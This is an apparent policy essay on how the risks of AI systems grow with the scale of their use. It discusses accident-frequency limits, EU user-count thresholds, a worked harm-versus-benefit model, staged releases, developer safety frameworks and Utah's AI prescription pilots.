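| F falls in proportion to N | one tenth | unchanged | one tenth |
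| F falls with the square of N | one hundredth | one tenth | one hundredth |

Even the British slope is strict for a growing system, because total expected harm must not rise. Neither slope accounts for the benefits of having more users.

The argument for a steep limit is that deaths don't measure all the harm an accident does. An explosion that kills a hundred people may fill every hospital in the region and leave a town without its largest employer. Estimates for very rare accidents are also the least reliable, so a regulator may want a wider safety margin for them.

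The case against stricter limits for larger accidents starts from the view that each death matters equally. A plant where an accident would kill ten people once in 100,000 years just meets the Dutch guideline. A plant where an accident would kill a hundred people once in five million years fails it by a factor of two, although its expected deaths are only a fifth as many. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that such limits lead to inconsistent decisions, because a plant can fail the limit for one size of accident however safe it is for other sizes. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the number of deaths predicts an accident's wider effects poorly. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 killed nobody directly but did lasting damage to the US nuclear industry.

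The disagreement is smaller if the extra damage can be measured, because a regulator could then add the harm from overcrowded hospitals to the total and count each death once. Squaring N is a rough substitute for this. It has no special justification for AI, where the extra damage from a large failure may grow faster or more slowly than N².

Where the regulator draws the boundary of a system also matters. Suppose ten medical products run on one model, and a fault in any of them would kill ten people. Assessed separately, each product meets the Dutch guideline if its fault occurs once in 100,000 years. But if the fault is in the shared model, all ten products fail together and a hundred people die once in 100,000 years, which is a hundred times the frequency the guideline tolerates for that many deaths.

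### Laws that count users

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because harm can spread through the products built on them. In practice, as Hacker and colleagues explain, the Act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

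That number is fixed once training ends, so it can't reflect the scale of deployment. Hacker and colleagues object that it may exclude a small system deep inside critical infrastructure and include a large one that few people depend on.

Annex XIII of the Act lets the European Commission consider reach when it designates further models. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users, without a threshold. Both criteria count users without measuring how often they use the model or how much they depend on it.

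Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce systemic risks such as illegal content and harm to elections. The threshold doesn't measure risk per use or total harm. For example, it covers a search engine with 50 million users and one cent of expected harm per user, or $500,000 in total, but not one with 5 million users and a dollar of expected harm per user, which is ten times as much in total. Severity and probability matter only after a company reaches the threshold, when it has to assess its risks.

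A size threshold can make sense even when risk per use is constant. A $5 million assessment costs 11 cents per user for a service with 45 million users and $111 per user for one with 45,000. The large service also has more total harm to prevent. But the law counts each service separately, so three platforms with 20 million users each would all fall below the threshold, even if they relied on the same faulty model. Hacker and colleagues treat such synchronised failures of several systems as a separate level of systemic risk.

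Regulators come closest to assessing whether failures get worse with scale when they oversee suppliers to banks. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They consider how many financial firms use the supplier and how large those firms are, whether the firms need it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it. The first list, from November 2025, included 19 companies, among them AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

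Supervisors ask how easily firms could replace a supplier. This takes into account what firms could fall back on, which a count of users doesn't. The criteria measure how bad a failure would be and leave out how likely it is, so a very reliable supplier can still be critical.

The same law counts indirect reliance through subcontractors and requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For essential services, the register must also include important subcontractors. Supervisors could use these registers to discover, for example, that forty banks' fraud checks all run on one model, even if the banks bought the checks from different companies.

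## How can scale enter a deployment decision?

Insurers and regulators mostly deal with systems that many people already use. A developer, hospital or government can consider scale earlier, when it decides how widely to release a system. A low failure rate in a pilot isn't enough for that decision, because the next million uses may do more harm than the last million.

### Five steps

1. Choose the measure of scale that drives the harm. For an agent that pays invoices, this may be payments per day, because bank staff can recall only so many in a day. For a hiring program, it is the share of local employers that use it.
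2. List the ways in which one use could change the risk of another. Could one fault produce more errors than staff can repair? Could a compromised agent infect others? Do several decision-makers judge the same person? Do more users attract attackers, or help the developer find faults sooner? Who could take over during an outage?
3. Draw the expected total harm, D(n), as a curve for each plausible scenario. One scenario should keep risk per use constant, for comparison.
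4. Compare marginal risk with marginal benefit. Expansion is worthwhile as long as one more use adds more benefit than harm, counting the harm to everyone.
5. Set a limit, which is a scale that the operator will not exceed without new evidence. Also set triggers, which are measurements that lead to an agreed action, such as a pause.

These steps aim for the highest expected net benefit. A decision-maker who could not cope with the worst event would also limit that event's size, as regulators do with F-N curves. That limit might restrict deployment to a smaller scale than these steps would.

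### A limit that a pilot would miss

Suppose a system handles n million uses a month. Each use brings a benefit of 1 unit, and total expected harm, in millions of units, is

D(n) = 0.2n + 0.01n².

The first term is the harm each use would do on its own. The second is the added harm from uses making each other more dangerous, for example when one compromised agent infects others.

A pilot with 100,000 uses a month would measure a harm of 0.201 per use. The benefit is about five times as large, so the proportional model suggests no limit on expansion, but the full formula suggests there is one.

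| Uses a month | Risk per use | Marginal risk | Net benefit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 20 million | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 40 million | 0.6 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 60 million | 0.8 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 80 million | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 |

Net benefit is n − D(n), or 0.8n − 0.01n². It peaks at 40 million uses, where marginal risk reaches the benefit of 1, and falls to zero at 80 million. Between those two points, the average use still does more good than harm, so an operator who looked only at average risk per use would keep expanding until no net benefit was left.

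Benefit per use can also change with scale, because people often adopt a system first for the tasks where it helps most. If the marginal benefit fell by 0.005 with each extra million uses, the best scale would be 32 million uses instead of 40 million.

### Planning for several curves

Nobody knows the formula for D(n) in advance, so an operator has to compare several. Suppose demand stops at 80 million uses a month and three scenarios seem equally likely. In one, risk per use stays at 0.2. In another, harm follows the formula above. In the third, risk per use is 0.2 up to 50 million uses. At that point the staff who repair the damage reach their capacity, and each further use adds 2 more units of harm.

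| Net benefit (millions) at | Constant risk | Rising risk | Threshold at 50 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million uses | 32 | 16 | 32 | 26.7 |
| 50 million uses | 40 | 15 | 40 | 31.7 |
| 80 million uses | 64 | 0 | 4 | 22.7 |

If the operator must commit to one scale, 50 million uses is best on average. A trigger can improve on this slightly. At 20 million uses, risk per use should be 0.4 in the rising-risk scenario and 0.2 in the other two, so the operator could agree to stop at 40 million if the measured risk per use exceeds 0.3. This raises the average net benefit only from 31.7 to 32, because in the rising-risk scenario the net benefit is only a little lower at 50 million uses than at 40 million.

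Knowing whether the threshold exists would be worth much more. If the operator also knew this, it could expand to 80 million when that was safe, and the average would rise to 40. But harm is the same in the constant-risk and threshold scenarios at every scale up to 50 million, so the harm observed at those scales can't show whether the threshold exists.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes how to estimate harm when data on AI failures is scarce. An assessor divides a process into stages, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The assessor gives each stage a probability distribution for its losses and uses a function called a copula to set how strongly losses at different stages are related. The assessor then simulates the process many times and calculates measures such as expected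 shortfall.

For a stage that AI takes over, Perrier uses the distribution from a similar older process and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure. The results can depend heavily on ε. If an ordinary picking task causes $10 of losses on average and an extreme failure costs $10,000, an ε of one in 1,000 roughly doubles the average loss, to $20. Perrier suggests revising such guesses as real data arrive. The method compares a process with and without AI, so an assessor who wanted to draw D(n) would have to repeat the simulation at several scales and decide how the links between failures change with n.

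### Why a developer expands too far

In the example, the best scale is 40 million uses if the decision-maker counts all the harm. A developer that pays for only part of the harm will choose a larger scale. Suppose it collects the whole benefit of 1 per use through its prices but pays for a share s of the harm. Its profit is then n − s(0.2n + 0.01n²), which is highest at n = (1 − 0.2s)/(0.02s).

| Share of harm the developer pays for | Scale it chooses | Net benefit to society (millions) |
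|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 million | 16 |
| 75% | 57 million | 13 |
| 50% | 90 million | −9 |
| 25% | 190 million | −209 |

This table assumes that demand does not run out. At 50 per cent, the developer earns 40.5 million units a month while society as a whole loses 9 million, so a developer that paid for none of the harm would have no financial reason to stop.

The result also depends on the developer's share of the benefit. If the developer received half the benefit and paid for half the harm, it would stop at 40 million. If it paid for all the harm instead, it would stop at 15 million, which is too early. Stricter liability can therefore discourage useful deployment when most of the benefit goes to other people.

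Users face the same problem. Suppose the system is free and each user bears the average risk, 0.2 + 0.01n, where n is the number of uses in millions. People keep joining until that risk equals their benefit of 1, at 80 million uses, because they ignore the 0.01n of harm that each use adds to others. At the best scale, 40 million uses, that harm is 0.4, and a charge of 0.4 per use would stop expansion there. A cap would have the same effect, but both require a reasonable estimate of how risk rises with scale.

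### What a staged release can and cannot reveal

Developers can learn how risk per use changes with scale by releasing a system in stages. If a million uses in one day produce no independent failures, the 3/m rule gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about three in a million on the rate of such failures. But those uses provide only one day's evidence about a fault that would affect all of them at once.

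Suppose the system runs for 90 days without such a shared failure. The upper bound on the daily probability of one, p, comes from (1 − p)^90 = 0.05, which gives about 3.3 per cent, or about twelve shared failures a year. To lower the bound to one a year, the developer would need about three years without a shared failure, and adding users would not shorten that period.

It may also be better to count updates than days. If shared failures come from faulty updates, 90 days with weekly updates contain only 13 trials, and the upper bound is about 21 per cent per update. Developers can collect more evidence by testing updates on a separate copy of the system, if it resembles the real one, or by studying the update records of similar products.

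A developer who deploys in stages can detect a gradual rise in risk if harmful incidents are common enough. In the worked example, risk per use is 0.21 at a million uses a month and 0.24 at four million. If each incident causes 100 units of harm, the developer would see about 2,100 incidents a month at the smaller scale and 9,600 at the larger one. Constant risk would have produced about 8,400 at the larger scale, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If each incident causes 100,000 units of harm instead, the expected numbers are 2.1 and 9.6, compared with 8.4 for constant risk, so the developer could not tell rising risk from constant risk.

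A stage also can't reveal a threshold above it, so a trial at 40 million uses would give no sign of the threshold at 50 million. Small steps limit the damage if harm appears quickly. At 52 million uses, risk per use would jump from 0.2 to about 0.28, and the operator could return to a smaller scale after losing relatively little. But they don't help if the staff shortage matters only during a rare shared failure, because the operator may pass the threshold years before one occurs.

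Some tests allow a small trial to reach a threshold that would otherwise appear only at a larger scale. If a pilot has a tenth of the planned traffic, the operator can simulate a large fault and give the repair team a tenth of its planned staff. The test is imperfect because a small team may organise its work differently, but it can show whether requests pile up faster than people can answer them. Such a test at Waymo before the San Francisco blackout would have made a much larger share of its cars send requests for help at once.

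The choice of users also affects what a trial can show. If one per cent of hospitals in every city try a system and it fails, they can send patients to neighbours that don't use it. Giving it to all the hospitals in one small city would show what happens when neighbours lose the system at the same time. This exposes the city to more risk, so the operator would need a fallback from outside it. Even this test would not show whether a whole country could cope.

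Attackers may ignore a small release, so a successful pilot is weak evidence that a larger deployment will be secure. Extreme-value forecasts don't solve this problem, because they assume that the mix of queries stays the same.

### Matching the measure to the cause

A cap on use is the most general measure, but other measures may reduce the same risk without turning users away.

| How scale adds risk | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
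|---|---|---|
| Failures exceed the capacity for repair | Cap on use, or more repair staff | Rivals may rely on the same staff |
| An attack spreads between agents | Separated groups | An attacker may enter every group |
| One update breaks every copy | Staggered updates | Some faults appear late |
| Every decision-maker makes the same error | Varied suppliers | Products may share a model |
| Nobody can take over in an outage | Tested fallbacks | A drill at one site misses crowding |

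Caps should cover everything that contributes to the harm. Suppose two developers' systems depend on the same repair crews, and D(n) applies to their combined use. If each developer considers only its own system and stops at 40 million uses, the total is 80 million and the net benefit is zero. A regulator or the crews would have to set a joint limit. Stopping at 40 million is also easier than returning to it from 80 million, because by then many customers may have closed their old services.

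Separating users into groups can remove the need for a low cap. If uses endanger only others in the same group, dividing them equally into k groups changes the harm to 0.2n + 0.01n²/k. With two groups, the best total scale doubles to 80 million and net benefit doubles to 32 million. The groups must not share passwords, documents, update channels or anything else that could carry a failure between them. Separation costs money and may stop users from working together, so the gain has to be large enough to justify it.

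Staggered updates limit how many users a fault reaches. Suppose a developer sends an update to one per cent of users and waits a day, long enough to find 90 per cent of serious faults. A seriously faulty update then reaches an average of 10.9 per cent of users (0.9 × 1 per cent + 0.1 × 100 per cent), instead of all of them. The delay is harmful when the update fixes a weakness that criminals already exploit, so urgent security fixes may need a shorter wait. Staggering also does not help with a flaw that every copy has had from the start.

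Using different suppliers helps most where a person or case would otherwise have no second chance. Employers could use the most accurate program for the first decision and a different one for appeals. If the first program rejects 10 per cent of good applicants and the second corrects half of those mistakes, 5 per cent are still rejected. The second program's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the cases the first gets wrong, which buyers can measure. In markets, Kohli's simulation suggests that varying the suppliers may achieve less than varying the selling rules.

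A fallback needs realistic practice. A hospital that turns off its AI for a quiet afternoon will learn whether staff remember the paper forms, but not whether they can manage a full emergency department or whether nearby hospitals could accept patients during the same outage. Joint drills are more expensive, but they test whether hospitals have enough spare capacity between them, which might run out in an outage if many of them have adopted the AI.

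Triggers should fire before much harm has occurred. For the invoice agent, the time staff need to answer a request is a better trigger than the number of lost payments, because a growing queue gives earlier warning. The operator also has to decide in advance who can stop expansion and what evidence would allow it to resume. Otherwise the decision will fall to people under pressure to keep a growing product available.

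### How leading developers treat scale

Leading developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI built their frameworks around assessing and reducing risks before release. They consider such assessments necessary but incomplete, because developers can't predict every way people will use a model.

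OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability triggers. It bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks have been sufficiently reduced. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

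In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The classification and the stronger safeguards that come with it would be the same for a thousand users as for a billion.

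That approach makes sense where a single use could be catastrophic. A developer should not wait for a large user base before protecting a model that can hack into power stations. Scale still matters, because more uses raise the chance that at least one gets past the safeguards. A capability trigger is less suitable for a mediocre hiring program or customer-service agent, which may never develop dangerous capabilities but could do great harm if a whole industry depended on it.

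OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adapts this approach to legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. Its main subjects are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Wide use could matter a great deal for manipulation, since the same slight bias could influence millions of people in the same direction.

Developers can also consider scale in release reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different safeguards for research, use by staff and release to customers, and OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The final stage includes protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale", but most growth in n happens after a model enters that stage. Further reviews at, say, ten million and a hundred million users would examine risks that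 did not exist at release.

OpenAI's existing process could include such reviews. OpenAI says that its reviewers can approve a release, ask for further evaluation or call for stronger protections, and that it will reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges. Evidence about scale will be found only if someone looks for it, for example by tracking whether incidents grow faster than use.

A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, could state the scale its evidence covers. A failure rate per 100,000 replies helps readers estimate average harm, but they would also need the expected number of uses, the likely effect of an outage and the assumptions about how risk changes with growth. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated deployment provide failure rates but don't measure harm that depends on how many uses fail together.

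OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and applies them to training runs, but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for deployment could include a maximum scale. If a company had shown that its support staff could handle a shared failure among five million users, it would need a new argument before accepting more.

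A developer can't assess every effect of scale alone. It doesn't know how many customers keep a rival's product as a backup, or how many rivals use the same data centre. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring after release, rules for companies and AI agents as well as models, and measures that help society withstand failures. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires some monitoring after release.

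### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A small medical pilot in Utah has stages that depend directly on the number of patients. Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults, using photographs and answers to medical questions. It can choose only from approved treatments and does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three levels of review:

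- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards.
- After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Doctors' time is expensive, which is a good reason to relax their review of prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month, which would hardly pay for a doctor to check every prescription indefinitely.

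Relaxing it assumes that later patients and later versions of the AI will resemble the early ones, and that a few hundred cases are enough to reveal the important errors. If a dangerous mistake affects one patient in 1,000, it has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39 per cent chance among the first 500. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations, but this figure does not give a rate of harm, because a disagreement may be a matter of taste or a serious error.

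Less frequent review can make the risk per use rise with scale. Suppose a faulty update makes the AI recommend the wrong treatment to everyone, and a doctor notices at the next review. With 20 prescriptions a day and daily reviews, the fault reaches about 20 patients. With 200 a day and weekly reviews, it could reach 1,400. Use has grown tenfold but the harm seventyfold, because the fault also lasts seven times as long. An automatic alert for sudden changes in the mix of treatments could reveal such a fault sooner, without a doctor having to read every prescription.

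A weekly sample of 50 prescriptions would have only a 5 per cent chance of including an error that affects one prescription in 1,000. For mild acne treatments, many missed errors would probably cause no more than irritated skin. The same sampling would be much harder to defend for drugs that can cause permanent injury.

Another pilot in Utah, of Legion's AI for renewing prescriptions, requires a level of agreement with doctors. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of the AI's first 250 decisions before they stop reviewing cases in advance, and with more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. This is safer than requiring only a number of patients, but an AI with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent would still pass the first test by chance about 13 per cent of the time.

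Doctronic's AI also renews prescriptions. A doctor must review its first 250 renewals in each category of medication, according to Fortune (2026), so experience with blood-pressure pills does not reduce the checks on another type of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system was still in its first phase when the results from its first five months came out.

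Reviewers' capacity also matters. In those early results, TechTarget reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. At that rate, 30,000 requests would send 8,400 cases to doctors, even after they had stopped checking the AI's recommendations. If the number of doctors did not grow with use, the patients referred to them would wait longer.

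Doctronic's founders hope to add some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk cases. For antibiotics, a review of individual patients would miss part of the marginal risk, because each unnecessary course helps resistant bacteria spread, which can make treatment less effective for other people. A doctor might approve of every prescription in a sample even if the total was too high, so the state would also need to monitor overall antibiotic use and resistance.

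The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This gives Nolla a reason to protect its own patients from harm as it grows. Liability is less effective against effects such as antibiotic resistance, because an injured person could rarely trace the harm to one company's prescriptions.

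A draft state bill from 24 November 2026 would define human review more strictly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that checking only a sample of outputs, or checking an output after the patient has received it, would not count as "meaningful review". Only the first stage of the acne pilot meets that definition. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and whoever controlled them could face malpractice claims.

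The draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. The permitted scale therefore depends on the number of reviewers. If a doctor can properly assess 100 prescriptions a day, a service that issues 10,000 a day needs 100 doctors, however accurate its AI was in the pilot.
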